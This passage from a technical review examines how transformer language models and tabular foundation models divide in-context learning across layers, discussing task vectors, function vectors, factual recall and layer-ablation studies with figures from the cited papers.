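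They also expected that removing the seven heads with the largest direct contributions would worsen predictions by 0.3 to 0.5 nats, but the effect was 0.16, with a confidence interval that includes zero. They predicted that fine-tuning on prompts with many examples would strengthen the brakes, since a preference for recent labels does more harm in those prompts. The brakes stayed the same, while the readers became about three times as important. None of these failed predictions contradicts the finding that writing comes before reading, but they show that the account does not yet predict how strongly each part acts.

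### Is looking up a label a learning algorithm?

Gao and Gao describe the process as retrieval and say they found no step that resembles fitting a rule or gradient descent. Yu and Ananiadou describe a similar process as metric learning, because the query and key matrices measure how similar two sentences are. But the model learned these matrices during training, and the prompt only supplies new pairs to compare.

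The readers still meet the definition of a learning stage, though only modestly. Each one averages the stored labels, giving more weight to examples whose class matches the query, like the Nadaraya–Watson estimator from the section on pasting. It never represents the rule separately from the examples, but a single attention layer that performs a gradient step doesn't either.

On prompts with two classes, the two methods are in fact hard to tell apart. Let x be +1 for a compliment and −1 for a complaint, and let y be +1 for "foo" and −1 for "bar". Suppose that a reader gives each matching label token the weight a and each non-matching one the smaller weight b. Because x_i·x_q is +1 for a match and −1 otherwise, the weighted sum of the labels is

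½(a + b)·Σ y_i + ½(a − b)·Σ y_i·x_i·x_q

If both labels are equally common, the first term is zero and the rest is proportional to the prediction after one gradient step from zero, so both methods give the same label. If one label is more common, the first term shifts the prediction towards it. Language models show this bias towards the majority label too. Yu and Ananiadou trace it to how attention adds up over the label tokens, as do Cho and colleagues.

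The methods would differ more on sentences that vary in several properties at once. If topic and tone varied independently and the labels depended only on tone, a fitted rule could learn to ignore topic, but a lookup based on overall similarity would keep using it. Gao and Gao's prompts do not test this, because the two classes come from separate pools of sentences, such as animals and food.

Conflicting examples provide another test. In Jiao and colleagues' experiments, one wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58, and it still did harm alongside seven correct ones. In the arithmetic task, 81% of Qwen3-4B's new errors followed the operation in the wrong example. An equal vote among eight examples would give a single wrong one an eighth of the weight, too little to change the outcome, so if these models vote, the votes are far from equal. But the models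 had to apply an operation to new numbers, so they may not have used the sentence-labelling circuit at all.

Lookup by similarity does not explain Gemma's behaviour on Bakalova and colleagues' five tasks. The last token attends to the examples' outputs, and they replaced the queries or keys for this attention with those from other prompts for the same task. Accuracy hardly changed, so the attention did not depend on which examples resembled the final input. Copying a stored label would not help with most of these tasks either, because the correct answer is not among the examples. A prompt that asks for the capital of Germany may Iist Paris and Beijing, but not Berlin.

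The examples have to convey something else, which differs between tasks. When Bakalova and colleagues patched in information from mismatched pairs, such as France with London, Gemma failed on four of the five tasks but kept more than 90% of its accuracy on the fifth, naming an athlete's sport. For that task, the examples only had to show that the inputs were athletes and the outputs were sports, because the model had already learned which sport each athlete plays.

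## Language models forming a task and then producing an answer

Gemma needs so little information from the examples to name an athlete's sport that a single activation might hold it. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) tested this idea with prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a language model continues with "Yellow". The paper proposed that the lower layers compress the examples into one vector, called the task vector, at the last arrow, and that the remaining layers apply it to the query, "Corn".

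### One activation that carries a task

An ordinary run cannot show this. The lower layers can attend to the query while they form the vector, so the vector might already contain the answer. The upper layers can also attend to the examples, so they might not need the vector. Hendel and colleagues used two runs to avoid both problems. In the first, the prompt contained the examples and an unrelated query, such as "Plum", and they recorded the last arrow's activation after some layer L. In the second, the prompt contained only the real query and an arrow, and they replaced this arrow's activation after layer L with the recorded one.

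The experiments covered 18 tasks with one-token answers, including translation, capitals and verb forms, in seven models. With the best choice of L, always an intermediate layer, the models kept about 80% to 90% of their usual accuracy. With neither examples nor a vector, they reached only 10% to 20%. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed if it beats the result without examples and comes close to the result with them. Most of the vectors in these experiments would meet that definition.

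The vector can also override the examples in a prompt. Hendel and colleagues used LLaMA-style prompts with examples of one task and inserted the vector from another. When the examples showed the past tense and the vector came from a prompt about "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time. Gibson and colleagues saw the same outcome in a much smaller network when they exchanged task vectors between Markov chains.

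In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced similar information to particular attention heads. They averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for a task. Then they ran the model on prompts with shuffled labels, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. In GPT-J, the function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effects. Heads identified this way are the function-vector heads that *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* compared with induction heads.

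Todd and colleagues added the vector to the last token about a third of the way up the network. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, counting only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples.

| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
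| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vector also works in ordinary prose. When prompted for a word's usual meaning, GPT-J gave the word's opposite 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it. Adding a vector in the late layers had much less effect. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers further computation in the layers above, instead of directly raising the probability of certain words.

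The choice of heads does not seem to be an artifact of the search method. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) builds function vectors from the heads whose outputs on a task deviate most from a predicted average. When the prompts used to select the heads changed, seven to ten of the ten heads stayed the same.

### How this differs from preparing data

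In Guo and colleagues' regression networks, the learning stage both infers the rule and applies it. If a task vector carries the rule in a language model, the model has inferred it by the middle layers, and the upper layers only apply it. The boundary between inferring the rule and applying it then falls in the middle of the learning stage.

Given the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, a network that prepares data passes the two pairs upward, and its upper layers work out both the weight 2 and the prediction 6. A network that forms a task passes the weight 2 upward, and its upper layers only multiply it by 3. A network could do both, because it may have to bind inputs to labels before it can extract a task from them. But if the upper layers lost access to the examples, only a network that forms a task would still answer 6.

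*Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024) applies this test to translation. It blocks all attention to the examples and instructions from a chosen layer upward. If the block starts at layer 20, that layer and those above it can use only the activations of the source sentence. If these do not yet encode the task of translating into a particular language, the model fails. The lowest starting layer at which translation still succeeds therefore shows the point by which the model can translate without the examples. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) cites this line of work as showing that task information emerges only after the initial layers.

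Masking has an advantage over patching a task vector because it leaves every token of the source sentence in place. The task doesn't have to fit into one activation, and the answer can be many tokens long. Masking shows that the upper layers can work without the examples, but not whether they use the examples in a normal run.

I expect a different result for sentences with arbitrary labels. In Qwen, the heads that read the label tokens start at layer 21, so a block from that layer upward should stop the model from finding the right label. Once the model has identified the task as translating into French, it can take the French words from its weights, but it can only get an arbitrary label such as "foo" from the prompt.

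It is also unclear how much the model learns when it forms a task vector. The model can already perform most of the tasks above, so the vector may only select one of them, as Gibson and colleagues' memorising networks select a stored chain.

### Where the task becomes readable

In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tracked how such a division developed in a 12-layer transformer as it learned linear regression with 16 features. Only four features mattered in each prompt, and they were always one of four fixed groups, so a network that identified the group had only four weights left to estimate.

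Early in training, the activations at layer 5 did not separate the groups, and the network's errors resembled those of a Lasso variant on all 16 features. Then one group formed its own cluster, and later all four did. Each time, the errors moved closer to those of regression on four features. Han and colleagues also replaced the layer 5 activation with another group's average, which sharply raised the error. While three groups still shared a cluster, swapping averages among them did not raise the error.

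The group does not determine the four weights, so the network must still estimate them from the examples. A network can therefore keep learning after it has identified the task. In this network, identifying the task seems to select which regression to run.

Networks don't always separate tasks. When Han and colleagues trained a transformer on a mixture of ordinary linear, sparse linear and leaky-ReLU regression, it solved all three, but the activations for the different tasks overlapped, and the tasks depended on the same attention heads. If one procedure works for all three, solving them doesn't require telling them apart.

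Han and colleagues tested language models on 12 tasks. In six, the model had to give the first word of a certain type in a sentence, such as the first noun. In the other six, it had to give the result of a logical operation on two binary numbers. To measure how well the task could be identified from the model's activations, they took the activation just before the answer, found the ten most similar activations from other prompts, and checked whether the majority came from the same task. The share of correct identifications, which they call task decodability, peaked in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Tasks with higher decodability tended to have higher accuracy.

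If the lower layers form the task, improving them should help most. Han and colleagues therefore fine-tuned either the first ten or the last ten layers. They also tried prompts designed to signal the task more strongly, without fine-tuning.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Word types: decodability | Word types: accuracy | Logic: decodability | Logic: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
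| First ten layers tuned | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last ten layers tuned | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Original with stronger prompts | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Tuning the first ten layers helped far more, but the comparison favours them. Their output passes through all the layers above, so tuning them can improve any later step, including applying the task. Tuning the last ten could not have raised decodability in the middle layers, because information does not flow back down to them. A third version with ten tuned middle layers would help separate these effects.

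Stronger prompts made the tasks slightly more decodable than tuning the first ten layers did, but raised accuracy on word types only to 34.4%. This is a problem for the simplest interpretation, because it means a decodable task is not enough for high accuracy. Tuning the first ten layers probably improved something else as well.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, measured how well each layer separates tasks. For two tasks, they divided the average variance within a task by the squared distance between the tasks' mean activations. A low ratio means that prompts for the same task have more similar activations than prompts for different tasks.

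This ratio falls through the lower layers, reaches its minimum at an intermediate layer, and then rises. A task vector works best when it is taken from the layer with the lowest ratio. The correct answer starts to be readable with the logit lens around the same layer. The paper's interpretation is that the lower layers compress the examples into a task, and the upper layers then bring in the query and produce an answer.

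The U-shape appeared in several transformers and in Mamba, but not in a language model with random weights, where the curve was flat. The shape therefore comes from training and does not require attention. The curve is descriptive, but it agrees with the results of inserting task vectors, which makes it more informative than a probe alone.

### An answer before its label word

Yang and colleagues found a different order in classification. They studied the last token's activations, mainly in Llama 2 70B, and distinguished separability from alignment. Separability is the accuracy of a simple classifier trained to tell the classes apart. Alignment measures whether the classes differ in the direction that the output matrix uses to choose between the label words.

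Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and the output vectors are (1, 0) for "positive" and (−1, 0) for "negative". If good reviews give the activation (0, 3) and bad ones (0, −3), a classifier can separate the reviews perfectly. But both label words score zero for either kind of review, so the model cannot choose between them. A later layer could solve this by turning the activations into (3, 0) and (−3, 0).

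With eight examples in the prompt, separability rose in the early layers and then levelled off, and alignment rose only afterwards. Without examples, separability was almost as high, although accuracy differed by 80% between the two settings. The early layers therefore mostly encode the query, with or without examples. The examples mainly add alignment with the label words in the later layers, so they influence the answer later here than the task-vector account suggests.

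Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, tested a similar order causally. They propose that a model first infers an answer in a form that does not depend on the label words, and then verbalises it, or converts it into one of the label words in the prompt. In one task, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. One prompt used the labels "true" and "false", and another used "cat" and "dog" in the same roles.

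Tao and colleagues copied the last token's activation at one layer from the true/false run into the cat/dog run. Suppose the model would answer "true" to the query in the true/false prompt and "dog" to a different query in the cat/dog prompt. If the copied activation contains an answer that is not yet tied to a word, the cat/dog run should now output "cat", which neither original run would have produced.

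In Gemma-7B, copying at layers 1 to 17 usually left the output as "dog". At layers 18 to 20, the output changed to the predicted word at least 70% of the time with nearly all sets of labels. From layer 21 on, the output was "true" increasingly often, so the original label word was already part of the activation. The pattern was similar in three other models and in tests on film reviews and news topics.

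The activation might have contained only a description of the query, which the upper layers of the cat/dog run then used to solve the task again. As a control, Tao and colleagues kept the sentences but changed the task in the run that supplied the activation, for example to recognising the kind of text. The receiving prompt still showed the original task, so it did not show how to get the right answer. The success rate rose in roughly the same layers and exceeded 50% in all settings but one, though it varied more. Tao and colleagues treat this result as weaker support because changing the task may alter much else in the activation.

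These activations carry more than a task vector does, because they already hold an answer to a particular query. But they don't yet hold everything the model takes from the examples, because the pairing of answers with arbitrary words takes effect later, as it does when heads read the label tokens. In classification with unfamiliar labels, learning therefore continues past the middle layers.

### Does the evidence for a double dissociation hold up?

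Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, locates the task much higher in the network than the other studies do, in MLPs about 75% to 92% of the way up. Kim distinguishes the schema, or type of task (such as naming a sport for each person), from the bindings, or specific pairs (such as Tim and basketball), and claims a double dissociation between them.

This is a design from neuropsychology for showing that two abilities depend on separate mechanisms. Suppose that damage to one brain region impairs speech but not comprehension. This could be because speech is more fragile, so any damage would affect it first. But if damage to another region impairs comprehension but not speech, fragility can't explain both results. The design requires measuring the effect of each of two interventions on each of two outcomes.

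In one experiment, Kim copied the output of a late MLP from a prompt that paired names with foods into a prompt that paired names with sports. The model's probabilities shifted towards foods in every trial. In the other, Kim copied the whole residual stream after layer 22 from a prompt that paired Tim with basketball into one that paired him with tennis. The model then answered "basketball" in 62% of trials.

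| What Kim copied | Shift to the other type of answer | Switch to the other specific answer |
|---|---|---|
| Output of a late MLP | 100% | Not reported |
| Whole residual stream after layer 22 | Not reported | 62% |

This does not establish a double dissociation, because half of the results it requires are missing. Copying the MLP output might also change the bindings, and copying the residual stream might also change the schema. The second possibility is very likely, because the residual stream after layer 22 contains everything the MLPs up to that layer have written.

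The two percentages are not comparable either. For the schema, Kim counted a shift in the total probability of a list of words, such as 50 food words. For the bindings, the model had to give one particular word as its top answer, a much stricter criterion. The model for the second experiment, OPT-1.3B, has only 24 layers, so its answer may be almost complete after layer 22. The patch could then succeed by moving the finished answer instead of a stored pair. Tao and colleagues left out the last layer because exchanging activations there exchanges the outputs.

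The paper is also inconsistent about when binding fails. In one comparison, bindings succeed 83.3% of the time when the model already favours the correct answer and 41.7% when it does not. Elsewhere, the paper reverses these two figures.

Kim's results show that late MLPs carry information about the type of answer. Replacing their output with output from another prompt of the same type preserved on average 113.8% of the effect of the examples, while output from a different type of prompt preserved 0.9%. This is compatible with the task forming in the middle layers. Late MLPs may then use the task to raise the probability of suitable words. If so, they start producing the answer after earlier layers have worked out the task.

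Yang and colleagues come closer to showing a double dissociation, although they do not use the term. They measured separability and alignment after removing the 10% of heads that acted most like previous-token heads and, separately, the 10% that acted most like induction heads. Without the previous-token heads, separability fell substantially and accuracy dropped from 80.57% to 33.11%. Without the induction heads, separability hardly changed, but alignment collapsed and accuracy dropped to 2.50%. Removing random heads left accuracy at 79.13%.

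The separation is not perfect, since removing previous-token heads also lowered the alignment measures that depend on the distance between the classes. Both outcomes are properties of activations, not abilities observable in the model's answers. Still, this experiment includes all four measurements.

### What a single vector leaves out

Hendel and colleagues tested only simple tasks and did not explain how the task vector forms. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose that this vector acts like a single example made by blending the examples in the prompt. They derived this from linear transformers for regression, where prompts have an arrow token between each input and its label. At certain critical points of the training loss, the first layer binds inputs to labels and writes weighted sums of the examples into the arrow tokens. The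 network then runs GD++, the update rule from the section on dynamical systems.

If the model has only one blended example, with input u and label v, a gradient step from zero gives the weight matrix

W = v·uᵀ

up to the step size. The prediction for any x is then v·(u·x), which is always a multiple of v. This is too limited for a task that works in both directions, such as swapping upper and lower case. Such a task requires W·a = A and W·A = a, so the vectors for a and A must both be multiples of v, and therefore of each other. That works only if A equals a or −a.

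Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on LLaMA-7B with ten examples per prompt:

| Task | One direction, examples | One direction, vector | Both directions, examples | Both directions, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| English to Italian | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The vector did much better on the two tasks the theory allows. It scored 0.98 on copying, where the output equals the input, and 0.73 on antonyms, which Dong and colleagues compare to a change of sign.

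The case-swapping result is the clearest because the model made no errors when the examples were in the prompt. When given the vector instead, it could find the right letter but not choose the right case. Some information about the examples must therefore reach the answer by a route that the vector does not capture.

Another possible explanation, besides the blending theory, is that the model chooses the direction of the task when it processes the query. A vector taken after a lower-case query would then mean "convert to upper case" and would fail on about half of the new queries. Under either explanation, one vector formed with a different query cannot replace the examples.

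Adding a fixed vector also misses part of what examples do to attention. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, write the output of an attention head as

u = w·u′ + b

where u′ is the output that the head would have if it could not attend to the examples, w is the share of attention that remains on other tokens, and b is what the head retrieves from the examples. If a head gives 70% of its attention to the examples, w is 0.3. A fixed vector can stand in for b, but it does not shrink u′, which depends on the query.

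This equation holds for any attention head, trained or not, so it is not evidence for stages. Xiong and colleagues used the equation by recording w and b for every head, averaging them over prompts, and applying the averages to queries without examples. Across eight tasks and four models, this worked better overall than earlier methods based on fixed vectors, which fail on tasks that require several steps of reasoning. They also disabled the intervention at one layer and token at a time to find where it mattered. The few important places differed from task to task, so no single layer L is likely to be the boundary for every task.

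### Tracing the examples and the query by patching

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) patched only part of an activation rather than the whole. The model's main task was to find a word from its description, such as "moon" from "Earth's natural satellite". In Llama-3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, they looked for a set of directions in which the last token's activations keep a similar structure from the middle layers to the late ones. They call this set the conceptual subspace.

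They then corrupted one part of the prompt and copied in the corresponding activation from an intact prompt, only along these directions. With 24 examples, patching near layer 40 recovered 91% of the lost log-probability when they corrupted the examples' descriptions and 88% when they corrupted the labels. When they corrupted the query, recovery reached 98% near layer 42 and was still 82% at layer 78.

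The attention heads show a similar order. The heads that mattered for information from the examples were in layers 17 to 40 and attended mostly to the examples. Above about layer 40, the important heads attended mainly to the query and the final delimiter. This is good evidence that the model gathers information from the examples by the middle of the network and then combines it with the query.

The result is weaker evidence that the subspace itself is special. As a control, Xu and colleagues patched the same number of random directions, which recovered far less. But their method favours directions along which the activations vary a lot, and the activations vary much less along random directions. A control with equal variation would be a stricter test.

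The subspace is also not the only route to the answer. Removing it at the most sensitive layers did not make performance collapse, though it lowered the log-probability of the correct word by more than 1, which cuts the probability to about a third or less of its original value. Patching effects were weaker in smaller models, which may rely more on other routes.

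## Recalling facts and predicting from tables: two further tasks

A language model continues "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The prompt contains no examples, so this fact can only come from training. If lower layers prepare data for upper layers here too, that division of work is not specific to learning from a prompt, and finding it when a model is given examples is weaker evidence that the upper layers learn from them. Some networks that predict from tables have such a division because engineers built it in, so they can be compared with networks that could develop one during training.

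### Early enrichment and late extraction of facts

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 facts that the model got right. Every prompt names a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (is owned by), and the model supplies the attribute (Apple). They propose that early MLPs write many attributes of the subject into the subject's last token. Information about the relation then moves to the last token of the prompt, where attention in the upper layers uses it to extract the requested attribute from the subject's last token.

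To test the first step, they applied the logit lens to the subject's last token and measured what share of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The share rose with depth to nearly 50%, compared with 4.1% for the average of the subject's input embeddings in GPT-2. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs to zero at this token cut the share at layer 40 by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

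To test the later steps, they blocked the prompt's last token from attending to other parts of the prompt, over several layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked at lower layers. So information about the relation reaches the last token in earlier layers than information about the subject.

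For 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one attention layer's output at the last token had the answer as its top word. For MLP outputs, the figure was 31.3%. The answer ranked only about 1,000th in the subject's own token at that point, so attention does more than pass on the most prominent word. Geva and colleagues also fed the later attention layers the subject's activations from early layers, before enrichment was complete. This reduced the extraction rate by up to 50%, which shows that extraction depends on the earlier enrichment.

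However, the lower layers do not store all the facts. In 30.2% of successful extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, an attention head's own weights linked the subject to the attribute. The upper layers therefore seem to add knowledge as well as select from what the MLPs have written.

### Later work on factual recall

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed the role of early MLPs in GPT and LLaMA models, but found that early attention matters more in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. Their tests on the Qwen-based models did not fully agree. Restoring early attention outputs in a run with a corrupted subject helped recall a lot, but cutting off those same layers did little harm. A third test, which set outputs to zero over five layers at once, again pointed to attention. The enrichment still happens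 early in all these models, so the result concerns which component does it.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found early enrichment in a language model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Restoring the first layer's attention scored 0.24 on the paper's measure of recovery, restoring the next eight MLPs scored 0.78, and restoring both scored 0.94. The MLPs apparently depend on what the first attention layer writes into the subject's tokens. There was a second peak at layers 18 to 25, but further analysis suggested that those layers only pass the information on rather than retrieve it.

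Other findings make the boundary between the stages less clear. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports redundancy among the layers that process the subject, and notes that enrichment and extraction can also take place at the relation's tokens and the last token. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied questions with several correct answers. It found that attention brought the subject's information to the last token, where late MLPs helped promote answers. Deep attention layers also suppressed answers the model had already given. The last stage can therefore involve more than a single lookup.

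In factual recall, the lower layers prepare information and the upper layers retrieve it. The upper layers are not a learning stage as defined here, because there are no context examples to combine and no new rule to infer. Information flows in a similar way in the sentence-labelling circuit, but that circuit takes its answer from the prompt, whereas the owner of Beats Music has to come from the model's weights. We therefore can't distinguish the two cases just by showing that information is written early and read late.

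### A split that engineers built in

Tables bring back learning from examples. A tabular foundation model takes the labelled rows of a table as context examples and predicts the labels of new rows. Its developers usually train it on millions of synthetic tables. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *TabICL*, built such a model from three separate transformers. Suppose it receives this table:

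| Age | Income (thousands) | Repaid a loan |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | no |
| 40 | 70 | yes |
| 60 | 55 | yes |
| 35 | 65 | ? |

The first transformer processes each column separately and turns every cell into a vector of 128 numbers that depends on the other values in the column. For example, 40 is the middle age but the lowest income among the labelled rows, so it gets a different vector in each column. The second transformer, with three layers, combines the cells of each row into one vector of 512 numbers.

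The model now uses the labels for the first time. It adds a vector for "no" to the first row and a vector for "yes" to each of the next two, which completes the token binding. In a third transformer, which has 12 layers, the labelled rows attend to one another and the unlabelled last row attends to them. A small MLP converts the result for the last row into probabilities of "yes" and "no".

Changing the first label to "yes" leaves the outputs of the first two transformers exactly the same. The architecture guarantees this independence from the labels, whereas researchers had to look for it in the trained regression networks.

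TabICL's main advantage over TabPFNv2, the leading earlier model, is speed. TabPFNv2 keeps a token for every cell throughout, so for n rows and m columns its attention computation grows as n²m + nm². TabICL's grows as n² + nm², because its last transformer handles only one token per row. With 10,000 rows and 100 columns, the expression for TabPFNv2 is about 50 times larger. The measured difference on a table of that size was smaller: TabICL took about 20 seconds and TabPFNv2 about 100. TabICL was about as accurate as TabPFNv2 across 200 datasets, and Qu and colleagues report that it did better on the 53 datasets with more than 10,000 rows.

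TabICL handles at most ten classes at once, so it divides problems with more classes into a tree of smaller ones. These smaller problems can all use the same row vectors, because the first two transformers compute them without the labels. In the last phase of training, which used the largest tables, the developers froze those two transformers and trained only the third.

But keeping labels out of the preparation makes it hard for the model to tell apart two columns with the same distribution of values, so rows such as (1, 5) and (5, 1) can end up with nearly the same vector. The original TabICL avoids this by encoding the columns' positions, although the order of columns in a table usually means nothing.

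Its successor, *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), loosened the split by adding the label to every cell of a labelled row at the beginning. Two columns with the same distribution often relate differently to the label, so adding it early helps the model distinguish them and lets it determine which columns matter before it compresses each row. Label-dependent preparation offers the same advantage in sparse regression. The change raised the model's rating by about 100 Elo points, equivalent to winning 64% of comparisons against the version without it. But it also gives up some of the reuse, because problems with many classes now require several passes through the column transformer.

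TabICL's success shows that a strict split works, but not that networks tend towards one, because training could not have moved the labels into the earlier modules. The same caution applies to the mesa-layer, which has exact least squares built in. Separate modules are also not necessary for good performance, because *TabSwift*, which uses only attention between rows, is competitive with both TabICL and TabPFNv2.

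### Does a division by depth develop on its own?

TabPFNv2 is a better test of whether training produces a division of work by depth, because its architecture doesn't impose one. All 12 layers have the same structure, with attention between the cells of a row and attention between rows, and the labels are present from the start as an extra column.

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, found signs of a division between lower layers that prepare data and upper layers that learn from it. They fitted a linear classifier to each layer's activations for the labelled rows and tested it on the unlabelled ones. Averaged over 49 datasets, accuracy stayed near chance through most of the network, then jumped from 0.47 at layer 8 to 0.78 at layer 9 (counting from 0). Attention between rows also becomes very selective at layer 9, where a single row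 receives 92.5% of the weight on average.

These attention weights can serve as votes for each row's label. If the unlabelled row in the example gave weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 to the three rows above it, "yes" would get 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. Votes counted this way correlated at 0.89 with the model's own probabilities. When Biloš and colleagues made the attention at layer 9 uniform, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, no better than always choosing the most common class.

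TabICLv2's predictions, by contrast, are close to those of a rule that averages the final vectors of each class and picks the class with the nearest average. The table shows the accuracy of both rules on each model's activations, including those of Mitra, another model with a token for every cell.

| Model | Its own predictions | Weighted vote | Nearest class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 0.854 | 0.804 | 0.523 |
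| Mitra | 0.860 | 0.815 | 0.769 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.864 | 0.470 | 0.854 |

Biloš and colleagues present these rules as describing the models' behaviour, not their internal computation. Even so, TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 seem to reach similar accuracy by different procedures.

In TabICLv2, a linear classifier reaches 0.812 on the row vectors before the final transformer has processed them, although that transformer holds about 95% of the model's parameters. The linear classifier also learns from the labels, so the result mainly shows that the earlier modules produce data from which even a simple method can learn, rather than that the final transformer, the supposed learning stage, does little. In this version, the earlier modules have also used the labels by that point.

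The late jump in TabPFNv2 is harder to reconcile with the results of Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger's *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026). They trained a separate output decoder for each layer of six tabular models, including TabPFNv2, and got good predictions from early layers in all six. The difference may come from how the activations were read. A classifier fitted to labelled rows can rely on the labels stored in them, and then fails on unlabelled rows until the network has copied labels there in a similar form. A decoder trained to predict the unlabelled rows does not have this problem. The jump at layer 9 may therefore reflect a change in how labels are stored more than the start of learning.

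Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, also found that the answer to simple arithmetic tasks is present early in TabPFNv2. A linear probe could read it from layer 5, but the model's own output matrix could not until about layer 8. For z = a·b + c, the inputs, the product a·b and the answer all became readable in the answer's token around layer 5. The researchers interpret the readable product as evidence that the model follows the order of operations, but the probes do not show that the product came first. Probes for the coefficients of a linear rule failed across separate tables. They worked when the researchers merged the tables and added a column showing which coefficients applied, but such a probe may only identify the original table.

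Removing layers gives clearer evidence that the first layers have a special role. Rezaei Balef and colleagues found that skipping an early layer usually did the most damage, while later layers could often compensate for the loss of a middle one. TabICL and LimiX-2M, which both process the features before the main transformer, depended less on its first layers. In models without this preprocessing, the first layers seem to do it instead. When Biloš and colleagues removed the first layer's MLP from TabPFNv2, the original probe lost 37.6 percentage points, but a newly fitted probe could still recover some class information. Much of that layer's work may therefore be putting data into a format that later layers can use.

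The division is much less clear above the first layers. Rezaei Balef and colleagues describe several stages, but one of them combines building features with forming labels, and they say the stages can overlap. In models with separate feature and label tokens, classes separate slightly earlier in the feature tokens than in the label tokens. This is consistent with preparation coming first, but the gap is too small to establish a clear boundary.

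The important layers may also change with the task. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) removed attention heads between features in the 18-layer regression version of TabPFN-2.5. Removing a head in layer 0 had the largest effect for y = a·b + c, while removing one in layer 16 had the largest effect for the squared sum of 50 features. They describe this as one head whose peak moves, but heads with the same number in different layers are separate heads with different weights. Removing the layer 0 head also had nearly as large an effect in the second task (0.066 standard deviations compared with 0.074), and two tasks are too few to establish a general shift.

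TabPFN-3 uses a design like TabICL's, with three column layers and three row layers before a 24-layer learning transformer. In *When Does Depth Help?*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied that transformer by fitting a separate readout to each layer. Average accuracy on 72 datasets was already 82.2% at layer 2 and rose only to 85.6% at layer 23. Rows close to examples of another class gained most from the extra layers. The representations of different classes moved apart mainly near the end, long after a probe could distinguish them, so even the layers designated for learning continue to reorganise the data.

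Gong and colleagues also replaced the 24 layers with repeated copies of one of them, which made predictions worse on average. This doesn't show that different layers are necessary, because no single layer had been trained to do the whole job. Rezaei Balef and colleagues trained a small model from the start to apply one layer up to six times. It performed almost as well as an ordinary six-layer model, while a single pass through one layer did clearly worse. The repeated layer might do different things on its first and last passes, because its input changes, but the same weights have to handle both preparation and learning.

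## Removing, reordering and exchanging layers: how sharp is the boundary?

Researchers have repeated, removed and rearranged the layers of trained language models without retraining them. If a model works in broad stages, small changes within a stage should do little harm, and changes that break the order of the stages should do much more. Unlike the pasting experiments, these don't involve training an input part.

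### Deleting and swapping single layers

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) tested four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 12 to 48 layers, by either deleting one layer, so that the residual stream passed through unchanged at that point, or swapping two neighbouring layers. On a million tokens of text, the altered models generally kept 72% to 95% of the original prediction accuracy. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one.

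The first layer was the exception, since deleting or moving it left the models almost unable to predict the next token. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in Pythia, but GPT-2's predictions mostly stayed the same. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also found that only the first layer was crucial. This is weak evidence that the first layer binds tokens or prepares examples. Lad and colleagues think it works more like an extension of the input embedding, and that without it all later layers receive data in an unfamiliar format.

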